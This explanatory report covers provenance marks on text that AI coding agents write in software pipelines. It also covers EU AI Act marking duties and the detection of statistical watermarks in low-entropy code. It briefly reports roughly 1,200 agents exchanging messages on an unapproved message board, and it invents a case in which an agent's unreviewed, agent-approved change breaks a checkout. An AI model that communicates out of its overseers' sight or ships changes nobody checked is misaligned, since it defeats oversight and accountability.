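# Should Text Written by AI Agents in Software Pipelines Carry Provenance Marks?

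## What do AI agents write in a software pipeline, and what marks can it carry?

AI coding agents are programs that use a large language model to read files, run commands and change code to carry out a task described in ordinary language. The most studied are Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Devin. Agents now write a noticeable part of the text from which companies and volunteers build software, and often no person reads it before it takes effect. A provenance mark is any sign, in the text or attached to it, that shows where the text came from. The choice among the several kinds of mark matters mostly to people who come to the text late, such as reviewers, auditors and engineers investigating a failure.

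### The pipeline

A software pipeline is the path a change takes from its author to the running program. It starts in a repository, which stores the project's files and every earlier version of them. A commit is a saved change to those files, with a message, an author's name and a date. Contributors who want their commits in the project's main version open a pull request. On a hosting service such as GitHub, this is a page where others can read the change line by line, comment on it, and accept ("merge") or refuse it.

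Automated programs then build the software and run its tests. If nothing fails, further programs may deploy the new version, which means installing it on the servers that customers use. Engineers call this automation CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) explains that teams control it with files in YAML, a plain-text format of names and values. These files specify each job's triggers, steps and conditions for running.

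Agents can write at any of these points. An agent handles a request in a loop in which the model reads what it has so far, calls a tool, for example to open a file or run a test, then reads the result and calls the next tool. An agent run is one execution of an agent on a task, with its instructions, model, tool calls and outputs. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. A single request took 10.8 tool calls and 4.3 minutes on average. The agent often submits the result as well. In the real sessions behind *SWE-chat* (2026), the last tool calls before an agent reported back were most often commands that commit or push its work to a repository. If a second agent reviews that work, a change can go from request to server without any human reading it.

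### Four kinds of output

Commits are the most familiar kind of text that agents write in a pipeline. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) gathered 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories for *Agent or Human?*. Between June 2025 and August 2026, the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines and had a 65-word message, compared with 21 lines and 9 words for people. Copilot was closer to people, with 26 lines and 14 words.

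An earlier comparison of whole pull requests, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), found the opposite: across 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people, the human ones were larger and touched more files. Its data stop in autumn 2025 and come from a collection in which Codex wrote about 65 percent of the agents' pull requests, according to *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026). Horikawa and colleagues had to leave Codex out because their rules could not identify its commits. Some of the disagreement probably comes from which agents each team counted.

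Test programs read a commit first, then a reviewer may read it, and months later so may anyone who wants to know why a line is there. A commit has plenty of room for a mark, since nearly all programming languages permit comments and the commit message is free text. Git, which stores commits for most projects, also supports trailers, which are lines of the form "name: value" at the end of the message. Its documentation gives the example "Signed-off-by: Alice".

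Configuration files are a smaller share of what agents write, but they act directly on running systems. Ghaleb found that YAML files made up 3.25 percent of some 712,000 file changes by five agents, and that a third of those YAML changes concerned CI/CD itself. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined files that define servers, networks and access rights. A change to one of these files can open a network path or grant a permission once a tool applies it. Before May 2025, agents in the sample opened fewer than 100 pull requests a month for such files. In May 2026 they opened 8,057, more than a fifth of that month's total. The median agent pull request changed between 247 and 302 lines, depending on whether the agent's involvement was declared, compared with 71 lines for people's pull requests.

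Configuration files are read mainly by programs, which differ in the extra text they accept. In YAML, a writer can add a comment after a # sign, and the program that loads the file skips it. JSON, another common format, has no comments. A writer can instead add a remark as an extra named value, but some programs reject unrecognized names.

Logs are the running records programs keep of what they do. Agents write to them when they report progress or summarize a failed test, and the software around the model, called the harness, logs the agent's own work. The Claude Code and Codex harnesses both do this by default. According to Zhu and colleagues, each session's log holds the user's messages, the model's output, and every tool call with its arguments and result, all with timestamps; the two products encrypt the model's reasoning. The median session had 25 tool calls, but a few had well over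 a thousand, which raised the average to 101. In *TraceDance* (2026), another collection of real sessions, the model's input by the last turn of an average Claude Code session was about 62,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 45,000 words.

Hardly anyone reads a log until something goes wrong, and even then mostly through a search tool. Many logs consist of one JSON object per line, so adding a field for a mark is easy, but the field may be wrong. For example, agent logs label each input with a role, such as "user". *TraceDance* found that the harness had generated about a quarter of the "user" inputs in Claude Code sessions and more than two thirds of those in OpenClaw, another agent program. An auditor who relied on the role would attribute those inputs to people.

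Messages between agents are the least settled of the four. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes helpers that return a result to the agent that started them, and teams whose members write to each other directly and share a task list. Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) note in *What Should Agents Say?* that most designs leave these messages as free-form prose, which every later agent re-reads as part of a shared history. They measured token use per task rather than per message. When two agents each held half the evidence for a question and discussed it freely, they used roughly 7,000 to 9,500 tokens per problem.

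When agents send messages to each other, the reader is another model, and the message format usually has room for a mark. The format that Google Cloud documents has a required message identifier, optional identifiers for the conversation and the task, and open fields for metadata and extensions. But a mark in those fields covers only messages sent through that channel. Drawing on an outside investigation, *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) reports that during an OpenAI evaluation in 2026, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had approved.

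### Four kinds of mark

A statistical watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's word choices that a detector holding the secret key can test for. In a simple version, *PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) derives a list of letters from a secret key and instructs the model to start its variable names and comments with those letters wherever it can. The detector counts how often the letters appear and calculates how likely that count would be by chance. Most schemes instead work inside the model, on the probabilities of individual tokens. Either way, the mark is in the words themselves, so it needs no extra line or field and is copied along with the text. It must also leave the code working, and a single wrong character can break a program.

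A label is a plain statement of AI involvement. The best-known is the trailer "Co-Authored-By: Claude", which Claude Code adds to commit messages. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) found Claude Code's pull requests by searching for that line. They found Devin's by its bot account, and those of Codex, Copilot and Cursor by the names these tools give their branches (separate lines of work within a repository). A label takes almost no effort to add, but anyone can delete it or put it under something they wrote themselves.

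A cryptographic signature is harder to fake. The signer computes it from the text and a private key, and anybody with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. The check fails if even one character has changed. An attestation applies the same technique to a machine-readable account of how a piece of software was produced, for example which build service produced a program from which commit.

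The run record is the stored log of an agent run, kept apart from the text that the run produced. It is by far the most detailed of the four, since it can include the instructions and every step that followed. But it adds nothing to the text itself, so an investigator who starts from a line of code can use the record only if someone kept it and there is a way to find it.

### Guessing from style

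Plenty of agent text has no mark. Barrak and colleagues distinguish disclosed agents from silent ones. Disclosed agents open a pull request under their own account or declare themselves in its description. With silent agents, a developer's account opens the pull request and only the individual commits show traces of an agent. Silent agents outnumbered disclosed ones by 2.6 to 1. The study counted changes with no trace of an agent as human, so the real figure for undeclared agent work is presumably higher.

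The remaining option is to guess the author from the style, which works well on some versions of the task. The classifier in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) told five known agents apart with an F1 score of 97.2 percent (F1 combines missed and false identifications, and 100 percent is perfect). But that test assumes an agent wrote the text. Separating agents from people is harder, and Ghaleb found in *AgenTag* that nearly all the evidence is in descriptions and commit messages, with very little in the code.

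Horikawa and colleagues tested detectors under realistic conditions, with labels removed and agents responsible for 5.9 percent of the commits, as in their data. Given one random agent commit and one random human commit, their best detector ranked the agent's commit as more likely to be machine-written about 86 times in 100. Out of 1,000 commits, 59 of them from agents, it flags about 88, of which 29 are from agents and 59 from people, and it misses the other 30 agent commits. Most of the signal was length. On commits of similar size from the same repository, a detector using 32 measured features ranked Claude Code's commit above the human one only 54 times in 100, barely better than chance. Style can help a reviewer decide where to look first, as Horikawa and colleagues also conclude, but it is a poor basis for claiming that an agent wrote a particular commit.

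### What a mark might answer

Fahad and colleagues define code provenance as a verifiable record of software's origin, authorship and history of modification. That bundles together several questions which are better kept apart, because a mark can settle one and leave the rest open:

1. Was it a machine?
2. Which model?
3. Which agent run?
4. On whose authority?
5. Has the text changed since?

An investigator can identify the vendor from a model's name alone, but not the run that wrote the text, because thousands of runs may use the same model on the same day, for different customers and with different instructions. The account name stored in a repository doesn't show whether anyone authorized the change. When an agent works under a developer's account, the repository records the developer's name whether she asked for the change, skimmed it or never saw it.

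Git shows any edit that somebody commits later, but not what a person changed between the agent's writing and the first commit. Revision is common; Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1 percent of Claude Code's merged pull requests underwent further changes.

Goli's five questions for security teams concern a running agent: who owns it, what it may currently do, why a particular action was permitted, what the agent had read beforehand, and whether anyone can stop it and reconstruct its steps. The five questions above instead start from a piece of text that someone has found.

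### A failed checkout

In an invented example, one line of an online shop's YAML file limits the checkout service to 200 database connections. One afternoon, a coding agent opens a pull request that changes the limit to 20. The agent works under the account of a developer who has switched off its co-author line. A second agent, which the shop uses for reviews, approves the request. The automated tests pass because they place only a few orders at once, and the pipeline deploys the change. That night, when many customers arrive, the checkout runs out of connections and orders fail.

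The engineer on call has a timestamped alert and an error log full of messages that no database connection is free. She finds the pull request through the list of the day's deployments. It contains one changed line, a tidy commit message of some fifty words about making connection settings consistent, the developer's name, and an approval from the review agent's account. She cannot tell from these whether the developer typed the 20 himself. If an agent did, she does not know which model it ran on, what somebody had asked it to do, or whether someone changed the number afterwards. Both harnesses probably kept session logs, on a laptop or a vendor's servers, but the pull request does not link to either.

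## Which agent output is marked today, and what does the law require?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required companies that provide text-generating AI there to mark the text it generates. This requirement covers little of what agents write in a software pipeline. Some providers mark more than the law requires because their watermark works inside the model and so marks everything it writes.

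### The duty and who has it

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read, and to give people a way to detect the mark. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. The article exempts standard editing such as grammar correction, changes that do not alter the substance of the input, and systems that the law authorises for criminal investigations.

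A provider is anyone who develops an AI system and offers it, or puts it to use, under their own name. In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission includes companies that build a system only for themselves. An online shop that uses Claude Code therefore has no duty under Article 50(2), but a shop that builds its own agent does. The second shop may rely on a watermark from the model's supplier, but it remains responsible for the result. Open-source systems are not exempt, and neither are providers outside the EU if people use the output inside it.

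Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the EU's AI Office is responsible where one company provides both the model and the system, as the Commission notes in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Anthropic provides both Claude Code and the model it runs on.

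The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. On 20 July, the Commission approved a draft that would apply only after formal adoption in all languages (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and includes the translations.

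### What the guidelines leave out

According to paragraph 67 of the guidelines, the marking duty exists to help people tell AI content from other content and so reduce deception. The Commission therefore sees no need to mark content that people will not perceive, or are not meant to interpret, verify or act on.

Paragraph 68 lists what the marking duty excludes. The most important exclusion for pipelines is source code, defined broadly as anything in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language that a computer is meant to execute or interpret. This explicitly includes YAML, JSON and infrastructure-as-code, and may include comments that form an integral part of the code. The duty also excludes messages that pass only between machines, single words, short labels, and material that stays inside a closed product-development process, unless that material is the final output.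 Under paragraph 63, an agent's reasoning and other intermediate steps need no mark either.

The principle fits code awkwardly, since reviewers do interpret, verify and act on code. Practical difficulty probably played a part. In December 2025, the first draft of the industry code of conduct that accompanies the law, the European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), still listed the marking of AI-generated software code as an open technical question.

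The table below shows roughly how the guidelines apply to a pipeline. The Commission itself names code, configuration files, reasoning and agent messages; the other rows are interpretation.

| Output | Must the provider mark it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and its comments | No | Paragraph 68 |
| YAML and JSON configuration | No | Paragraph 68 |
| README file or manual | Yes, if outsiders can read it | Text for people |
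| Pull-request description | Probably, in a public project | Text for people |
| Commit message | Doubtful | Text for people, but usually very short |
| Reasoning stored in a log | No | Paragraph 63 |
| Message from one agent to another | No, if no person sees it | Paragraph 68 |

A README file, which introduces a project to its users, is the clearest case for a mark. The law firm William Fry says the exclusion likely covers comments and docstrings (descriptions inside the code), but not separate documentation or explanatory text. READMEs are written for people to read, so a provider's objection that most are in Markdown, a markup language, would look weak.

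Text that stays inside a company may be exempt under paragraph 87, which covers some business applications. The output must be strictly technical, only a limited and predefined group of professionals within the organisation may see it, and there must be safeguards against it leaving the company. An in-house agent that writes pull-request descriptions in a private repository could meet these conditions. A vendor would struggle to rely on the exemption for a coding agent sold to the public, because it doesn't know which descriptions will be published.

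The exclusion for agent messages applies only as long as no person perceives them. This creates a problem when agent messages are investigated, because an engineer may have to read them a day after they were written, when it is too late to embed a watermark in the text.

### Agents that deal with people directly

A separate duty, Article 50(1), may matter more for pull requests. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. In paragraph 31, the Commission adds that an agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A hidden watermark does not satisfy this duty because the person must be able to perceive the notice.

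The Commission gives coding agents as an example of systems with this duty, but it exempts cases where the use of AI is obvious, such as code assistants and review chatbots available only to professional developers. A volunteer who maintains an open-source project and receives a pull request from a stranger's account is in a different position. The duty plausibly applies if an agent opened the request and answers her comments, but it does not apply if a developer read the agent's text and posted it himself, because the contact is then between two people. The silent agents that Barrak and colleagues counted, which work under a developer's account, could fit either case.

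### The Code of Practice and its 200 tokens

Most large providers intend to comply with Article 50(2) through the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. The code is voluntary, but the Commission has judged it adequate, so signatories can cite it as evidence that they comply. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic counts around 190 signatories. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to Information Age.

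The law firm Freshfields summarises the final version in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Providers generally need at least two layers of marking, such as a watermark and signed metadata. Free-form text needs only one layer because it cannot carry metadata. Providers must watermark such text if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, and may leave shorter text unmarked.

Most commit messages are probably below the 200-token limit, since even Claude Code's have a median of only 65 words. But that limit comes from the Code, not the Act. The guidelines also exclude short output, but their examples are single words and image captions, which are much shorter than a 65-word message. A provider that has not signed the Code would itself have to justify a 200-token limit.

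Neither document requires a run record. Under the Code, logging is an optional supplement to a text watermark and does not suffice on its own, as the law firm PLMJ points out. The Commission does not ask providers to keep a full history of where content came from and how it changed, and it tells them not to process information about the content's creator for marking. A mark that meets the legal standard can therefore show that a machine wrote a text without identifying the agent run or the person who authorised it.

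### Objections and the Commission's reasons

Critics of text watermarking mainly object that it will sometimes favour a less precise word when the model should choose the most fitting one. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the US law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes this criticism. The Code's drafters partly agreed, as they expected marking to reduce the quality of very short texts. Anthropic replies that its method has no practical effect on quality, because it only changes the source of the randomness used to choose between words the model would have considered anyway.

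The burden on providers is also disputed. The first draft of the Code required several unspecified layers of marking, as well as fingerprinting (storing a compact signature of each output for later comparison) and logging "where necessary". After interested parties submitted written comments, the drafters made fingerprinting and logging optional and allowed the single layer for text, as Freshfields recounts.

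In paragraph 85, the Commission accepts that some marking would cost too much for the little it adds. It defends the duty as a protection against impersonation, fraud, misinformation and manipulation at scale. These are good reasons to mark a fake news article, but they have little to do with a failed deployment, where the engineer already knows that agents work in the pipeline and needs to find out which one made the change, and why.

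### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mark

Of the marking schemes with public details, Anthropic's is the broadest. According to its support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, all text from supported models carries a watermark, whether it comes from the Claude app, Claude Code, the API (the interface through which other programs call the model) or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supported models range from Claude Opus 3 to the current Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the marking by region.

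Claude's watermark also extends to code, which the law exempts. It works only where several words would do equally well, for example in comments, and code has few such places. A commit may therefore contain very little usable signal even though the marking is always on.

Anthropic also warns that text from some older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature, top_p or top_k from the default. These settings control how freely the model picks among possible next words. Developers of automated pipelines often lower the temperature to get more repeatable output, which makes the watermark less reliable in pipelines where there may be no human reader.

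The scope of OpenAI's marking is less certain. According to one unconfirmed account, OpenAI marks eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU and leaves marking off by default in its API. Information Age had expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to apply their marks worldwide. If the unconfirmed account is right, a company that builds its own agent on OpenAI's API gets unmarked text until a developer switches marking on. That company may itself be the provider under Article 50(2), so whether to switch marking on may also be a legal question.

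Google uses SynthID, a system from its DeepMind laboratory, to watermark most of the text its AI generates, according to Information Age. Claude's watermark is a version of the same method. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has built SynthID into the systems that run Gemini. It is unclear whether this includes text that developers get through the Gemini API or from Google's coding tools, so a team that depends on either should ask Google before assuming the text is marked. Google has also signed the Code, according to *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

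Companies that run a downloadable model on their own servers can add a watermark themselves. Google has published the code of its text watermark for use with Hugging Face's software, which many developers use to run such models. A company that adds the watermark holds its key, and can test its pipeline's text for the mark without asking a vendor.

### Who can use the detectors

ArentFox Schiff notes that only the provider that holds the secret key can test for its watermark, and that outsiders cannot independently confirm the result. The mark therefore benefits only those with access to the provider's detector.

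The guidelines and the Code differ on who should have access to detection tools. Under paragraphs 75 and 76 of the guidelines, people who may be exposed to the content should have a means of detection, ideally a public tool that runs on their own device. The Commission tolerates providers' own detectors only until common standards exist. According to PLMJ, the Code restricts access to less reliable methods, including watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists. That restriction may be justified if untrained users would take an uncertain result as proof, but it also excludes most of the people who work with pipelines.

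Anthropic currently offers its text detector as a private preview. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply. So can selected companies that need to check their own Claude output to meet their obligations under the Act. The engineer at the online shop fits none of these descriptions, since she is trying to explain a failed checkout. Access would not help her much anyway, because the pull request is short and Anthropic acknowledges that detection works poorly on small samples.

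Signatories must make their detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. Freshfields lists several ways to do so, including a common interface that forwards each query to the right detector, a marker in the content that points to the right detector, and a detector that the signatories run jointly. An investigator with access would then no longer have to try each vendor's detector in turn.

### Logging duties for high-risk systems

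The AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically while they operate. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties apply in addition to those in Article 50, and the Commission stresses that meeting one set does not satisfy the other.

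An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to be in the high-risk class, which covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and the safety components of critical infrastructure. An agent could qualify if it performs a safety function for an electricity network, or if a company uses it to evaluate its developers' performance. A bank's credit-scoring program must log its own operation, but that duty does not by itself extend to the agent that wrote the program.

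## How does a statistical watermark work, and why does code hold so little of it?

The watermarks of Claude and Gemini are embedded in the way the model picks each token. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A statistical watermark makes this draw depend on a secret key. When one token has nearly all the probability, the software almost always draws that token with or without a key, and code has many such tokens.

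### The green list

The scheme that is easiest to follow, and that much later work builds on, comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each new token, the software takes these steps:

1. It feeds the last token or last few tokens, together with the secret key, into a hash function. The result is a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
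2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ (gamma) of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. It adds a fixed bonus δ (delta) to the logit of every green token.
4. It draws the next token from the resulting probabilities.

Suppose an agent is writing a comment, and "avoid" and "prevent" each have a 50 percent chance of being the next word, but only "prevent" is green. A bonus of δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4, which raises the probability of "prevent" to 88 percent. The green list changes with the preceding words, so "avoid" may be green elsewhere.

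The bonus hardly matters where the syntax determines the token. After `for i in range(10)`, Python requires a colon. If the colon has a probability of 99.9 percent and is red, it still appears at least 99.3 percent of the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans red tokens, but it would rule out the colon about half the time, so it is useless for code.

### Counting the green tokens

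The detector needs the text and the key, but neither the model nor the prompt. It recreates the green list at every position, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where T is the number of tokens tested, g is the number of green ones among them, and γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary. Text written without the key should contain about γT green tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of that count, so z measures how many standard deviations the text lies above chance.

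With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones. If a text has 130, z is 30 divided by 7.07, or 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which unmarked text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000. At that threshold, with δ = 2 and a small model from 2022, they detected 98.4 percent of watermarked 200-token continuations of news articles. The watermarked continuations averaged 159.5 green tokens.

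The failures are more relevant to pipelines. One was an ice-hockey update full of times in different time zones, which reached only z = 2.4 because the template left the model few choices. Another was a passage that the model had memorised and repeated almost word for word, which scored z = −1.1.

The same pair of tokens always gets the same colour, so text written by a person that repeats one green pair fifty times could look watermarked by accident. Counting each repeated sequence only once prevents this, but then a configuration file with the same setting under thirty headings gives the detector far fewer tokens than its length suggests.

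### SynthID-Text and its tournaments

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthID-Text, which Google uses and Anthropic adapted for Claude. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and uses the key to choose among them in a knockout tournament, without a green list.

The watermark hashes a key with recent tokens (the last four in the published experiments) to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament. To anyone without the key, these scores look like coin tosses. A three-round tournament starts with eight candidate tokens, which can include duplicates. In each match the token with the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random.

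Suppose the next word in a comment has a 50 percent chance of being "avoid", 35 percent "prevent" and 15 percent "reduce". The draw produces "avoid" four times, "prevent" three times and "reduce" once.

| Round | Scores in this round | Matches | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | avoid 0, prevent 1, reduce 1 | avoid–prevent, avoid–avoid, reduce–avoid, prevent–prevent | prevent, avoid, reduce, prevent |
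| 2 | avoid 1, prevent 0, reduce 0 | prevent–prevent, avoid–reduce | prevent, avoid |
| 3 | avoid 0, prevent 1, reduce 0 | prevent–avoid | prevent |

The agent writes "prevent". With these scores, "prevent" wins 63 percent of such tournaments, whereas an ordinary draw would pick it 35 percent of the time. The detector later recomputes the word's scores of 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. It does the same for every token and takes the mean over the whole text. Unmarked text averages about 0.5 and marked text somewhat more. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Each extra round adds less evidence than the one before, because each round leaves less choice among tokens for the next.

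### What "non-distortionary" means

A watermark is non-distortionary if, averaged over all possible keys, every token keeps the probability that the model gave it. Tournament sampling achieves this when each match has exactly two competitors. Before anyone has chosen a key, each of two different tokens is equally likely to get the higher score, so the match favours neither. The watermark may make "prevent" more likely after one set of preceding words and less likely after another, but in the long run the word appears as often as it would without the watermark.

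The green list distorts token probabilities. With δ = 2, a token with a probability of 1 percent whose only rival has 99 percent appears about 2.3 percent of the time, averaged over all the ways of colouring the two. This makes little difference in a comment, but in code the unlikely token may be a bug.

An additional rule, called repeated-context masking, keeps the probabilities right for a whole text. If the preceding four tokens have already served as a context in the same response, the software draws the next token without the watermark. Google's evidence that watermarked text reads no worse is that users' approval rates with and without the watermark differed by no more than 0.02 percent across about 20 million Gemini responses. Those responses came from chatbot conversations, so they provide little evidence about code.

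Because the watermark leaves the probabilities alone, it depends entirely on the model's uncertainty. If "avoid" has all the probability, then all eight candidates are "avoid", and "avoid" wins whatever its scores are. The detector then finds scores that average 0.5, as in unmarked text.

The same happens everywhere in a text if a developer sets the temperature to 0, which makes the software always take the most likely token. *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for several schemes on Llama 2, with a false-positive rate below 2 percent. A non-distortionary scheme by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson needed 93 tokens for detection at temperature 1, 190 at 0.7 and 890 at 0.3, and detection was impossible at 0. The green-list scheme needed only 65 tokens at temperature 0, because its bonus can lift a green second choice above the model's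 first choice and so change what the model writes.

### The arithmetic of forced tokens

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. A choice between two equally likely tokens has 1 bit of entropy, while one between tokens with probabilities of 99 and 1 percent has only 0.08 bits.

Forced tokens carry no watermark, and they also make the watermark in the free tokens harder to detect. Suppose an agent writes 200 tokens of code, of which the syntax and the task force 160. About half of those, 80, are green by chance. Of the 40 free tokens, the watermark makes 36 green. The total is 116, which is 16 more than expected by chance, so z is 16 divided by 7.07, or 2.3, well below the threshold. A test of the 40 free tokens alone would give z = 5.1. The surplus of 16 green tokens is the same in both tests, but the forced tokens add random variation that hides it.

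If γ is 0.5 and the watermark turns 90 percent of the free tokens green, the expected z-score is 0.8 × f × √T, where f is the share of tokens that are free. Text in which every token is free reaches z = 4 after 25 tokens. If only a fifth are free, the text needs 625 tokens, 25 times as many. A detector that could ignore the forced tokens would need a text of only 125 tokens.

The detector has no record of which tokens were free. That depended on the prompt, and Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) point out in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* that the entropy of a response generally can't be calculated without the prompt. A detector can instead estimate where the choices were by running a model over the finished code. Schemes designed for code rely on this kind of selection. For example, *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) applies the green list only at steps with enough entropy, according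 to the summary in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2025).

The length of a very short text limits its z-score, no matter which tokens are selected. If every token is green, z equals √T, so reaching 4 takes at least 16 tokens. A 12-token configuration change can reach only about 3.5.

### How little choice code leaves

Measurements show that code has less entropy than prose. *WaterMod* (2025) found lower average entropy per token in Python exercises and school mathematics than in ordinary web text. The tokens where the model has a real choice are also unevenly spread, and the same word can be a choice in one place but not in another. *EARL* (2025) examined code for designing computer chips and found almost no entropy in closing keywords and numbers, but more in words such as "if" and "begin", which decide what the program does next.

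Current models' word choices in prose are also more constrained than they look. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) report in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* that in routine tasks with Llama and Mistral models, the most likely token had a probability of at least one half at more than 90 percent of steps. They also calculated the largest difference in average score between marked and unmarked text that any non-distortionary scheme scoring tokens as 0 or 1 can guarantee. This difference is proportional to 1 − λ, where λ is the highest probability that any single token may have, so at λ = 0.99 it is a fiftieth of what it is at λ = 0.5.

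Watermarks are probably even weaker in text from better models. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further. Bahri and Wieting tested two chat models on ordinary questions. For the 20 percent of prompts with the least entropy, the watermark alone classified 75 percent of texts correctly, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. A classifier trained on writing style raised accuracy to over 95 percent. Such a classifier is unlikely to help much with commits, because Horikawa and colleagues found that style reveals little when commits are the same length.

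The entropy of a whole response is the sum of the average entropies at its individual steps, so these figures already include the choice between different ways of writing a program. A programmer can solve the same task with a loop, a library call or a recursive function. Those are real choices, and they are counted at the few tokens where the versions differ, even if each version consists mostly of forced tokens. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) argues that schemes which work token by token miss much of the choice between whole sequences. This is a fair criticism of how existing schemes use entropy, but it does not show that code has more entropy than the figures suggest.

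### The limit for any scheme

Suppose an agent given certain instructions writes the same configuration change 90 percent of the time. A person could type the same characters, so if the detector may flag a person's text under at most 1 percent of possible keys, it can flag this change under at most 1 percent of them, whoever wrote it. In at least 89 percent of its attempts, then, the agent writes this change and the detector misses it. Huang and colleagues prove the general form of this bound for every possible non-distortionary watermark.

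Letting a watermark distort the output improves detection only as much as it changes the output. If the agent would otherwise always write the same text, a watermark that may alter it in 5 percent of cases improves detection by at most 5 percentage points. If the text is a setting with only one correct value, the agent would write a wrong value in those cases.

For longer texts, Huang and colleagues calculate how many tokens the best possible scheme needs at given error rates. The number grows as ln(1/h)/h, where h is the average entropy per token. For the earlier schemes they compare, it grows as 1/h². If the entropy falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the best scheme needs 20 times as many tokens as before, and the earlier ones need 100 times as many. This leaves room for better watermarks, although the proof assumes that all tokens are independent and equally unpredictable, which is far from true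 of code.

Christ and colleagues add that a model's average entropy is a poor guide to any particular text. They describe an imaginary model that nearly always gives the same one-token answer and very rarely a long random one. Its average entropy can be arbitrarily high, but almost none of its answers can carry a mark. Whether a text can carry a mark depends on the entropy of that specific output, which they define as the number of random bits it took to produce it. An agent whose code is very varied overall may therefore still write a line that holds no evidence of a watermark.

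The most recent theory is more encouraging for long texts. In *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) construct a watermark that nobody without the key can detect and that survives random substitutions of nearly half the tokens. It requires one bit of entropy in a constant fraction of the tokens, whereas earlier schemes this strong needed an amount that grows with vocabulary size. The guarantee depends on a cryptographic assumption and holds only for sufficiently long passages.

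### What each output can hold

The table applies the green-list test to typical pipeline outputs. It assumes that γ is 0.5, that the watermark turns 90 percent of free tokens green, and that a line of code has ten tokens. The shares of free tokens are rough guesses. The figures are only a guide to Claude because Anthropic has not disclosed its settings, as Desyatirikov (2026) notes in *Watermark Claims Under Test*.

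| Output | Tokens | Free tokens (assumed) | z if all tokens were green | Expected z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 60 lines | 600 | 20% | 24.5 | 3.9 |
| Block of comments | 40 | 60% | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Claude Code commit message, 65 words | 87 | 60% | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| Short configuration change | 12 | 10% | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| One line of a structured log | 50 | 10% | 7.1 | 0.6 |

Long functions can hold a mark that is just detectable. On these assumptions, a Claude Code commit of the median 60 lines would pass the threshold a little under half the time. Much of a commit may also be code that the agent copied from the existing file, and copying leaves little choice about what to write. Depending on the implementation, the watermark may switch off entirely in copied code. Desyatirikov altered SynthID's published software so that masking also covered contexts from the prompt. When the small open model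 Qwen2.5-3B then copied text from its prompt, the choice that followed carried no watermark. Whether Claude's version does this is unknown.

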